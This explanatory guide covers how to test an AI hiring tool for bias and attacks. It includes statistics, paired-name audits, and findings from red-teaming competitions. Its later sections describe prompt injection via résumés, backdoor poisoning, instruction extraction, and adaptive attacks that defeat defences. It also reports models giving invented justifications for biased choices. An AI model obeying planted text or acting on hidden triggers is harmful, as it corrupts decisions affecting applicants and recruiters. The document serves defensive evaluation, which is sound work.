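All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. In the employer's example, suppose that qualified people have an average score of *x* in both groups and unqualified people have an average score of *y* in both. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its share of qualified people, so 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 for group A and 0.3*x* + 0.7*y* = 0.3 for group B. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means that the tool never makes a mistake.

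Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. For example, if qualified applicants average a score of 80% in both groups, calibration requires unqualified applicants to average 20% in group A and about 9% in group B. The result also holds for scores that people assign, so replacing the tool with human judgement wouldn't avoid the conflict.

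The theorems concern only the differences between groups that follow from unequal base rates, and a tool can easily produce larger ones. If the employer's tool found 80% of the qualified people in group A and 60% in group B, unequal base rates alone would not explain the difference.

### Choosing a measure

No tool can satisfy every measure, so the assessor has to ask which error harms whom. When the hiring tool overlooks a qualified applicant, that person loses an interview and probably never learns why. When it shortlists an unqualified one, a recruiter loses some time and another applicant may lose a place. The first error is usually worse for applicants, so the true positive rate is a sensible main measure for this tool. In criminal justice, a false positive can deprive someone of their freedom, so the false positive rate matters far more there than in hiring. In the health programme,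 the algorithm harmed sick patients by leaving them out.

Precision still matters because it affects how recruiters behave. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when a score means different things in different groups, its users have an incentive to treat the groups differently. A recruiter who noticed that 23% of group B's shortlisted candidates were unqualified, against 11% of group A's, might discount everyone in group B, including the 48 who were qualified.

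The selection-rate ratio is more contested. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment, where law or policy may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Loftus and colleagues object that achieving them can mean treating similar people differently because of their group, which is sometimes illegal. In the invented test, raising group B's selection rate to four-fifths of group A's would mean shortlisting 72 members of group B. The recruiters judged only 60 members of that group qualified, so at least 12 of the 72 would be unqualified by their standard. Whether to move the cutoff is a decision about controls that can't be made from the measurement alone.

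The ratio, however, has the great advantage of not depending on anyone's judgement of who is qualified. The other measures do, apart from conditional parity based on a factor such as the job. Suppose the recruiters who judged the test applications shared the tool's bias against career gaps, and wrongly marked as unqualified 20 people in group B whom the tool also rejected. Group B would then have 80 qualified people instead of 60, and the tool would have found 48 of them. Its true positive rate for group B would be 60%, not 80%, so the apparently perfect result would hide a 20-point gap.

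The employer should therefore treat the ratio of 0.69 as a reason to examine the label, even though the error rates match. It could ask a second panel to judge a sample of rejected applications with the career dates removed, or compare the judgements with how people later performed in similar jobs, although performance data exist only for people who were hired. If these checks confirm the base rates of 50% and 30%, the gap in selection probably arose before the tool was used, perhaps because of who heard about the vacancies. The employer may still want to address that, but changing the model would be the wrong way to do it.

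### How many people a test needs

The 80% rate for group B is based on 60 qualified people, 48 of whom reached the shortlist. The usual approximation for the margin of a 95% interval is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60), or about ten percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. For group A, with 400 qualified people, the margin is about four points. Group B could therefore be at a substantial disadvantage even though the rates in the table are equal.

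The selection-rate ratio is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.55 to 0.86. The test therefore can't establish that the long-run ratio is below four-fifths, but it does show that the selection rates differ, because the whole interval is below 1.

Before the test, the assessor should decide how large a gap would matter and how many people it would take to find it. Suppose a fall from 80% to 70% would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting it, at the conventional 5% level of significance, the number of qualified people needed in each group is about:

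(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

With only 60 qualified people in group B, the employer's test would miss a gap of that size more than half the time. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate, but it would be weak evidence that no such gap exists.

If 30% of group B's applicants are qualified, finding 290 qualified applicants takes about 970 applications, nearly half of what the employer receives from the group in a year. Sampling group B more heavily than its share of applicants makes sense, because adding more people from group A would barely improve the comparison. The assessor would then calculate each group's rates separately so that the uneven sample wouldn't distort them.

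Combined groups make the problem harder. A tool can treat women and men equally on average, and older and younger people equally on average, and still disadvantage older women. Suppose each of these four invented groups contains 100 qualified people:

| True positive rate | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Older | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| All ages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

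Anyone who checked sex and age only separately would find no bias. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their study, which compared Black and White patients and could not examine people with combined racial and ethnic identities.

In a test of 1,000 applications, a combined group such as qualified older women may be tiny. If there are 25 of them, an observed rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. With 12 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant when no real difference exists. A simple correction is a stricter significance level for each comparison, but then the number needed to detect the ten-point fall rises from 290 to about 510 per group.

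Calculation can't make up for a lack of people in the data. The assessor can choose the most important combinations of characteristics in advance, using what recruiters and applicants have said about likely problems, and can combine several years of applications if the jobs haven't changed much. For groups that remain too small, the assessor should report the uncertainty interval and state that the question is open. Reading the individual rejections may still reveal a cause, such as a misread gap in employment. It can also help to test copies of the same application with a name or another detail changed, since the assessor can make as many copies as needed.

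### When group data are missing

Many employers don't know which group an applicant belongs to. They can ask on a voluntary form that neither the recruiters nor the tool can see, but applicants who answer may differ from those who don't. For example, applicants who expect discrimination may be the least willing to give their ethnicity.

A common alternative is to infer group membership from names or addresses, but errors can change the result. Suppose a program correctly identifies 90% of group A and 70% of group B in the invented test. It would label 220 people as group B, of whom 140 belong to group B and 80 to group A. If the errors are unrelated to who gets shortlisted, the apparent selection rates are 44% for group A and 36% for group B. The ratio is 0.82, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule, which it failed when true group membership was used.

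An assessor who knows how often the program assigns people to the wrong group can use those error rates to estimate the true figures, though with a wider interval. The error rates should come from the employer's own applicants, because a program that works well in one country or age group may do badly in another. Correcting for mistakes is harder when they are related to the outcome. If the hiring tool reacts to distinctive names, and the program uses the same names to identify group B, it will pick out the people most exposed to the bias. The measured gap could then be larger than the gap for the group as a whole.

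The United States is losing one source of comparison data. On the same day as its vote on the four-fifths rule, the EEOC voted to end a 1966 requirement that large companies report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers every year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports cover staff, not applicants, so they could not have replaced the employer's own records.

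The EU, by contrast, has let more organisations use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Its data-protection law gives special protection to information such as ethnic origin, religion and health, though not to sex or age. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Its stated reason is that a deployer's actions can also cause bias. This reasoning fits the case of an employer that writes its own instructions.

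The permission has limits. The processing must be strictly necessary, and for those newly covered it must concern biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. Six conditions also apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures restrict reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
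- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the sensitive data were necessary.

Europe's data-protection authorities asked in January for the extension to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. Article 4a does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. It also doesn't mention inferred group membership, so an employer that guesses ethnicity from names would be wise to apply the same safeguards.

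The employer holds the applicants' data and the provider runs the model, but the ban on sharing seems to rule out sending the provider a file of applicants marked by ethnicity. The employer could instead collect the shortlist results, match them to ethnicity on its own computers, and give the provider only the totals for each group. Because of the deletion rule, a test after the next model update may need newly collected data, so the employer should plan for that before it deletes the first set.

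## How is bias tested in a system built on a language model?

Selection rates and error rates suit a model that does one task and gives a yes-or-no output. Bias is harder to measure in a system built on a language model. Its output is often free text, and if a summary describes one applicant more warmly than another, there is no decision to count. Many decisions also have no correct answer to score against. Because the same model serves many tasks, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) calls for more disclosure about each system and for tests under different designs and inputs, rather than a fixed standard like the four-fifths rule.

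A paired test checks whether the system treats two applications the same when they differ only in the applicant's apparent group, so nobody has to decide who is qualified.

### The paired test, step by step

Social scientists have long sent employers matched applications under different names to look for discrimination. The version for a language model has five steps:

1. Collect realistic cases. The employer could take past applications, replace the identifying details, and run them through the complete tool with its real job descriptions. The set should include strong applicants, weak ones and plenty near the cutoff.
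2. Make copies of each case that differ only in a group signal, usually the name. One copy should have no name, to show whether having a name matters at all.
3. Run every copy several times, in separate sessions and in random order, because a language model can answer the same question differently.
4. Compare the decisions, the scores and the wording across the copies.
5. Compare the differences between names with the differences between repeated runs under one name. Only the excess is evidence that the name had an effect.

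Each group needs several names because, as Webster (2025) points out in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a name can also suggest social class or region. Invented contact details also need care. Webster found afterwards that many of the made-up email addresses in the test résumés matched real accounts.

The method would miss the harm this employer's team suspects, which is that an instruction favouring unbroken employment disadvantages group B. Two copies of one application have the same career gap, so the tool would mark down both, and the test would show no difference. The team could compare copies with and without the gap to measure how strongly the tool reacts to it, but would still need selection and error rates for real applicants to find out whether group B is harmed more.

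### How a small average gap can hide large shifts

Suppose the tool scores 100 applications twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. With the group B name, five scores rise by ten points, five fall by ten, and the other 90 stay the same. The average difference is zero, but if the shortlist cutoff lies between the two scores in all ten changed cases, the name determines whether those ten applicants are shortlisted.

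Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern in résumé summaries. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from official US job descriptions, matched them to real vacancies, and gave each résumé eight names, covering men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. Four language models then wrote nearly a million four-sentence summaries. The first three sentences had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to assess how well the applicant fitted the job.

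The facts barely changed with the name, and the average tone hardly differed between groups, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed much more. One applicant for a chief executive's job had "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but "staff management" under a Black man's. A program that rates how strongly a text portrays someone as taking initiative gave the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90. A human reader might see less of a difference, so a second experiment, on hiring scores, is more informative.

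In that experiment, two models scored each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of all name pairs in which changing the name moved an applicant across a cutoff of 6.

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence of the summary | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models read the résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, those differences became negligible, but individual decisions became less stable. An audit that compared only group averages would have recorded an improvement and missed the loss of stability.

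Much of this instability occurred even without a name change. Of the cases whose wording shifted most under a new name, 72% to 88% also shifted unusually far when the model ran again with the same name. This suggests a simple check: run each application twice and send the unstable ones to a person. The check would miss the remaining 12% to 28%. The experiment also used artificial résumés and had models do the scoring, so it can't show how often a recruiter's decision would change.

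A small average gap also matters if it always disadvantages the same group. In an experiment by An and colleagues with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men 0.30 points out of 100 lower than equally qualified White men. At a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, this gap reduced a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers.

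### What the audits found

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large test by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a visa, approve a loan or make a job offer. They made a version of each for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, which produced 9,450 questions. They measured the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes" to each question.

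Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who weren't White than for White men, and less likely to answer yes for people over 60 than for younger people. The racial differences were much smaller when only a name indicated the person's race. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the differences but not their direction.

Tamkin and colleagues found that telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or telling it to ignore demographic details, substantially reduced the average gap in log-odds, to about 0.15. A gap of that size would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 54%, while a gap of 1 would raise it to 73%. The model's decisions otherwise stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 92% between the answers before and after.

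The test cases had faults. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human raters saw only 29 of the 70 scenarios. In two of the 70, "yes" was bad for the person concerned. One of these asked whether to suspend the person's account permanently. A method that treats every "yes" as a benefit gets the direction of the bias backwards in such cases. Two faulty cases would hardly change an average over 70, but they are a good reason for a person to read every case before a test.

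Anti-bias instructions proved less reliable in more realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in their models until the prompt included details about the employer. Although they tried four different anti-bias instructions, adding a description of Meta's company culture produced racial gaps of 6% to 9% in interview rates in three leading models that answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the description's language about diversity made the models favour Black candidates, but removing that language left a bias of similar size.

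Karvonen and Marks also found that models favoured résumés that mentioned a historically Black college, even when the résumés had no names, so removing names isn't enough to prevent bias. An assessor has to compare outcomes rather than rely on the model's explanations. In the 63 résumés they examined on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed, the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

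*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, gave nine models pairs of equally qualified candidates. When the models had to choose one, they selected White men least often overall, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When the models could decline to choose, most still picked a candidate in more than 10% of pairs. Some justified the choice with a difference that didn't exist, such as "better formatting".

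### Why the results point in different directions

By the usual definition of bias, a tool that favours minority candidates without justification is as biased as one that disadvantages them. Audits differ on which groups are disadvantaged, partly because they compare different groups. In An and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above White men, White women 0.22 above, and Black men 0.30 below. If each racial group had equal numbers of men and women, the average gap between Black and White candidates would be less than 0.1 points. A test of race alone could therefore miss the disadvantage to Black men.

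The measured bias also depends on the model and the job. Webster tested eight free chatbots, some in both a fast and a slow version, with identical résumés under 18 names. For a human-resources job, the fast version of LeChat scored résumés with White men's names about six points lower than the same résumé without a name. The slow version of Gemini similarly scored résumés with Black men's names lower, although the statistical evidence was weaker. In the audit by Castleman and colleagues, the preference for women and Black candidates was weaker or reversed for a sales job that required German.

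Training may explain some of the differences. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the people who rated the model's answers during training may have had different preferences from the average voter, or that the model may have overgeneralized from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. An and colleagues and Castleman and colleagues also suspect over-correction. None of these audits tested that explanation, which would require comparing versions of a model trained with and without such examples.

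The type of system may also matter. Webster cites an audit by Wilson and Caliskan in which models preferred White-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85% of tests. The audit tested retrieval models, which rank documents by how well they match a description. These models may have had less of the training that teaches chatbots to avoid prejudice.

An assessor therefore can't predict which group the employer's tool will disadvantage, and should test for differences in both directions. Newer models have since replaced all the ones used in these audits.

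### Can a tool look fair because it can't judge?

A tool that gave every applicant 80 points would pass any paired test without assessing their qualifications. Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality". The fast version of Grok gave a highly qualified finance candidate the same average score whatever the name on the résumé, and its average score for a suitable human-resources candidate didn't vary by name either. Webster then submitted résumés for the wrong jobs. For the human-resources post, Grok gave 92 to the suitable candidate, 92 to a call-centre manager and 89 to the finance candidate. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same three people 83, 61 and 24.

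A second test used two service-industry résumés, neither of which showed the qualifications to be a finance director. One also contained financial terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok scored the ordinary résumé 15 and the one with financial terms 92. It could distinguish some unsuitable candidates from suitable ones, but apparently by the vocabulary in their résumés.

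Webster concludes that a bias audit needs a test of competence alongside it. The design is easy to copy, although the audit used only a few résumés and the free versions of chatbots from 2025. Castleman and colleagues offer a finer test. They started with 186 job advertisements and generated a résumé that met each one's requirements. They made a better version by adding preferred qualifications and a worse one by removing required ones, so they knew the right choice within each pair in advance without using past hiring decisions.

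When the candidates differed by one qualification, the models chose the better one in 44% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and on which program had written the résumés. With three differences, the range was 73% to 99%. In most of the errors, the model refused to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. Accuracy was about nine points lower on real résumés from Reddit, so the results on artificial résumés probably overstate the models' accuracy.

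The employer can combine the two kinds of test by giving the stronger résumé a group A name and the weaker one a group B name, then swapping the names. An accurate, unbiased tool would select the stronger résumé both times. An inaccurate tool would often select the weaker one under either arrangement, and a biased tool would make more mistakes under one arrangement than the other. Castleman and colleagues found similar error rates across groups when one candidate was clearly better. Differences between groups appeared mainly when the candidates were equal, so the employer needs to test both equal and unequal pairs.

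### Do general bias benchmarks predict anything?

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models. Lum, Anthis and colleagues argue in *Bias in Language Models* (2024) that most bias benchmarks are "trick tests", with contrived questions that few real users would ask. In one typical item, the model reads that a physician hired a secretary because "she" was overwhelmed with clients, and is asked who "she" is.

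To check whether bias benchmarks predict behaviour in ordinary use, one study of seven models applied three measures of gender stereotypes about occupations to both benchmark questions and three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three benchmark measures, but in only two of the nine combinations of measure and realistic task. Picking one of the three sizes at random would have been right about three times. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a good result on bedtime stories is weak evidence of how a model will behave in hiring.

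However, the study by Lum and colleagues is small, as they acknowledge, with seven older models and one kind of stereotype, and they didn't draw their prompts from a systematic review of real ones. Broad tests can also cover uses that nobody has built yet, which is one reason Tamkin and colleagues gave for inventing 70 decisions. Some findings carry over between similar uses. The biases that Karvonen and Marks found went in the same direction for all three companies they tried, and in the audit by Castleman and colleagues, the models that judged best on technology jobs generally did well on other jobs too.

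These replies support using a benchmark to compare models or to notice a change after an update, but a good score still isn't sufficient evidence for a particular use. Karvonen and Marks give the clearest reason, since the models they tested passed a simple test about hiring and then failed a more realistic one.

### What system cards report, and what the employer still has to test

A system card is a developer's report of the tests it ran on a model before release. In two recent system cards, Anthropic divides its evaluation of bias and integrity into three parts: political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), and election integrity. BBQ checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. Lum and colleagues use it as an example of a test that is far from realistic use.

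In these documents, "bias" can also mean political bias. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it trains and evaluates Claude for bias by the standard of political even-handedness, which means treating opposing political views with equal depth and quality. A model could meet that standard perfectly and still rank equally qualified applicants differently because of their names.

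None of the three parts tests hiring decisions, so the employer has to run its own paired test on the complete tool, including any summary that recruiters read. With 300 past applications, four names from each group and three runs per name, the test requires 7,200 readings, fewer than the tool handles in a year. The employer should also include pairs in which one candidate is known to be better, and résumés submitted for the wrong job. It should decide beforehand how many changed decisions it will accept.

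## How could the system be attacked, and how is that tested?

In a bias test, the assessor chooses the applications, whereas an attacker looks for an input that the system handles badly and tries another if that input fails. Before release, the assessor therefore has to work out who might attack the tool and how, and then seriously try those attacks.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling is a structured search for possible attacks. The team asks what is worth attacking, who would attack it and with what access, where untrusted input enters, and what an attacker could make the system do.

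*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists four goals an attacker may have: making the system unavailable, making it produce wrong results, obtaining private information, and getting around restrictions on its use. The team can start from these goals to list what is worth attacking. In the employer's tool, places on the shortlist are the obvious target. Applicants' personal data and the employer's instructions to the model are also valuable to outsiders.

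The team then describes attackers by what they can reach. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) uses three positions: someone in the supply chain who can tamper with the software or model before it arrives, an outsider who can send requests to the running service, and an insider with authorised access to data. A job applicant is an unusual outsider, who submits one file and may hear nothing for weeks. An attacker's knowledge of the system also matters. Vassilev and colleagues call attackers who know everything about the system "white-box" and those who know little or nothing "black-box". Most applicants are close to black-box attackers, but they could practise on a public chatbot.

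Untrusted input is anything that someone outside the team can change, such as the résumé, the cover letter, any web page the tool opens from a link in a résumé, and the provider's model updates.

The team can then combine the answers. The details in this table are invented.

| Attacker | Access | What the attacker could make the system do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Their own résumé | Rank them above better-qualified people |
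| Data thief posing as an applicant | A résumé | Reveal other applicants' details, if the tool can look them up and send messages |
| Saboteur | The application portal | Slow down or stop just before a deadline |
| Employee of a supplier | The model or its training data | Favour any résumé that contains a secret marker |

A manager who uses a valid login for the wrong purpose needs no attack at all.

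### The main classes of attack

In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which scores or classifies, from generative AI, which produces text or images. The hiring tool uses a generative model for a predictive task, so its assessor needs both parts.

**Altered inputs.** In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. The change may hardly matter to a person, but it can affect the result because the model relies on statistical patterns. Researchers have made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs this way. A job applicant who copies every keyword from the advertisement is attempting something similar.

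An attacker can **poison the training data** to change what the model learns. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses the training data to link a chosen pattern to a chosen result. The model behaves normally until an input contains the pattern, so ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss the attack. Developers often collect training data from many websites that no single organisation controls. Vassilev and colleagues warn that poisoned behaviour can survive later safety training. A simpler version could arise in hiring if the provider retrained the tool on past shortlists, because applicants who had manipulated their way onto those lists would become examples of good candidates.

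In an extraction attack, an attacker can send many queries and use the answers to infer whether a person's record was in the training data, recover parts of the data, or build a copy that behaves much like the original model. Attackers often use the copy to practise another attack. Extraction can also reveal the instructions given to a language model. In research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the instructions for some combinations of model and dataset. An applicant who learned that the employer's instructions favoured unbroken employment could adjust the dates on a résumé.

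**Prompt injection.** A language model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé through the same channel, so it cannot reliably tell a command from a document. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. They call prompt injection "indirect" when the planted text comes from a third party, and note that the victim is often the system's own user. Here, that would be the recruiter, who would receive a worse shortlist. Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority over others, but no current method stops every attack.

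### Why tools and private data raise the stakes

The damage from an attack depends on what the system can do. If the employer's tool can only read a résumé and return a score, a successful injection produces a wrong score. If it can also search old applications and send email, the same weakness could expose thousands of people's details.

The danger is greatest in an agent, a system in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a web page, and reads the result before choosing the next. Each result can contain more planted text. For every tool and data source, the team should ask what would happen if an applicant controlled it.

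The user may not notice an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant whose user asks about urgent messages. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

### Does planted text work in recruitment?

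Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, ran an experiment close to the employer's case. They built 200 recruitment cases. In each, one candidate met all three criteria (education, experience and skills) and the others met two. They then added text to one of the weaker candidates' files. The table shows the share of cases in which the model chose the best candidate before and after this change.

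| Model | Command to hire the candidate | Invented recommendation, such as from a chief executive | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.5% → 25.5% | 64.5% → 44.0% | 64.5% → 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% → 61.5% | 82.0% → 73.5% | 82.0% → 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% → 55.0% | 80.0% → 74.5% | 80.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% → 94.5% | 83.5% → 41.5% | 56.5% → 47.5% |

The command misled three of the four models. Gemini 3 Pro did better with it, but its accuracy without any added text varied from 56.5% to 91% across the experiments, so the size of that gain is doubtful. It did far worse with an invented recommendation. A tool can therefore pass a test of planted commands and still be easy to fool with false praise. That matters because Zhang and colleagues found that most hidden text in real résumés is professional content, not commands.

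The last column shows why an attack test needs a control. Irrelevant text lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy even more than the command did. In separate runs with GPT-4o, the command raised the weaker candidate's share of selections from 13% to 38.5%, but irrelevant text alone raised it to 28%. An assessor who compared only the original file with the one containing the command would have attributed the whole rise to the model following the command.

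Planted text also had no effect on GPT-4o when the choice was easy. When the other candidates met only one of the three criteria, the model chose the best candidate 99% of the time with or without the command. The employer should therefore test planted text in résumés near the cutoff. It can't rely on these percentages for its own tool, because newer models have replaced all four that Tang and colleagues tested, and they used only a handful of candidates per case.

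### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal. Suppose the employer takes 300 résumés that fall just below the cutoff and makes two copies of each, one with a hidden command and the other with harmless hidden text. The tool shortlists 27 of the copies with the command (9%) and 12 of the others (4%). The command therefore raises the shortlisting rate by about five percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points.

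Even a low rate matters when there are many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the provider improves the tool until only 0.5% of planted texts succeed, and attackers plant 100 texts a year, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in the first year. Over five years, or 500 attempts, it is about 92%.

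Real attempts are rarely independent. If 50 applicants copy the same text from the same website, they will probably succeed or fail together. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt at a strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The success rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, whereas independent attempts would have given 38% and 99%. A likely reason is that some test situations were easy to attack and others very hard, so further attempts at the hard ones achieved little. An assessor should therefore measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from a single one.

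If none of 300 attempted attacks succeeds, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. For *n* attempts with no successes, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. A rate just under 1% would still let nearly one of the employer's 100 planted texts succeed each year, on average. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones tested.

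### What public competitions found

Red teaming tests a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. Two public competitions have red-teamed agents on a large scale.

The earlier one, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew almost 2,000 people, who made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Text planted in outside material worked 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for commands typed directly to the agent. For prohibited actions alone, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The organisers then selected a set of attacks for further tests, in which most models broke their rules within ten attempts in nearly every test situation.

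Dziemian and colleagues ran the later competition with the security company Gray Swan, several AI developers, and British and American government institutes. It covered only attacks that used planted text. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In most cases a program checked the action and a language model judged the answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

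Those percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if the response looked promising. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across the models. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. The averages in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* must also be calculated differently from its total, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. Comparing headline rates from the two competitions could easily be misleading.

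A low average can also hide weak points. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 situations included in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Because an attacker needs only one successful attack, the employer may find the number of situations in which at least one attack worked more useful than the average.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-step attacks, because participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to cause. The bound isn't strict, because the average includes attempts by beginners and a skilled attacker might succeed more often. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have made them more vulnerable. When they reran a set of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

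In the reruns, between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of 41 situations and on nine models. Attacks in another family put harmless material, such as a job application, before the harmful command. An applicant who can't experiment on the employer's tool could therefore develop an attack on a different model, with a fair chance that it would work on the employer's tool too.

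### Why a fixed list flatters a defence

An easy way to test a defence is to run a published list of attacks against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that the results can be misleading. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

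The team then attacked each defence adaptively. In an adaptive attack, a person or program tries an attack, sees how close it came to succeeding, changes it and tries again, often knowing how the defence works. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

| Defence | Fixed list | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marking out trusted text, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
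| Training the model on known injections (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |

Detectors that screen text before the model reads it did little better. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

A fixed list of attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is. The defence's developers may have used the same attacks, or very similar ones, to build it. The list also consists of attacks that worked on earlier models, and real attackers have no reason to keep using ones that now fail. Tang and colleagues, for example, found that a planted command lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.5 points without a warning in the model's instructions, but raised it by 0.5 points with one. They didn't test the warning against anyone trying to get round it.

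How much this matters depends on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence. Against one defence, their program succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. A typical applicant has neither advantage and gets no feedback except a rejection. Many will paste in text they found online, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a detector can stop some of those attempts. But if the provider sells the same tool to hundreds of employers, someone with a trial account could run thousands of experiments and publish what worked. The employer should use a fixed list as a quick check after each update, and base its estimate of the risk on adaptive tests.

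### What system cards report

Developers now publish some of these measurements. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave separate results for each setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An employer that saw only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model operate a graphical interface.

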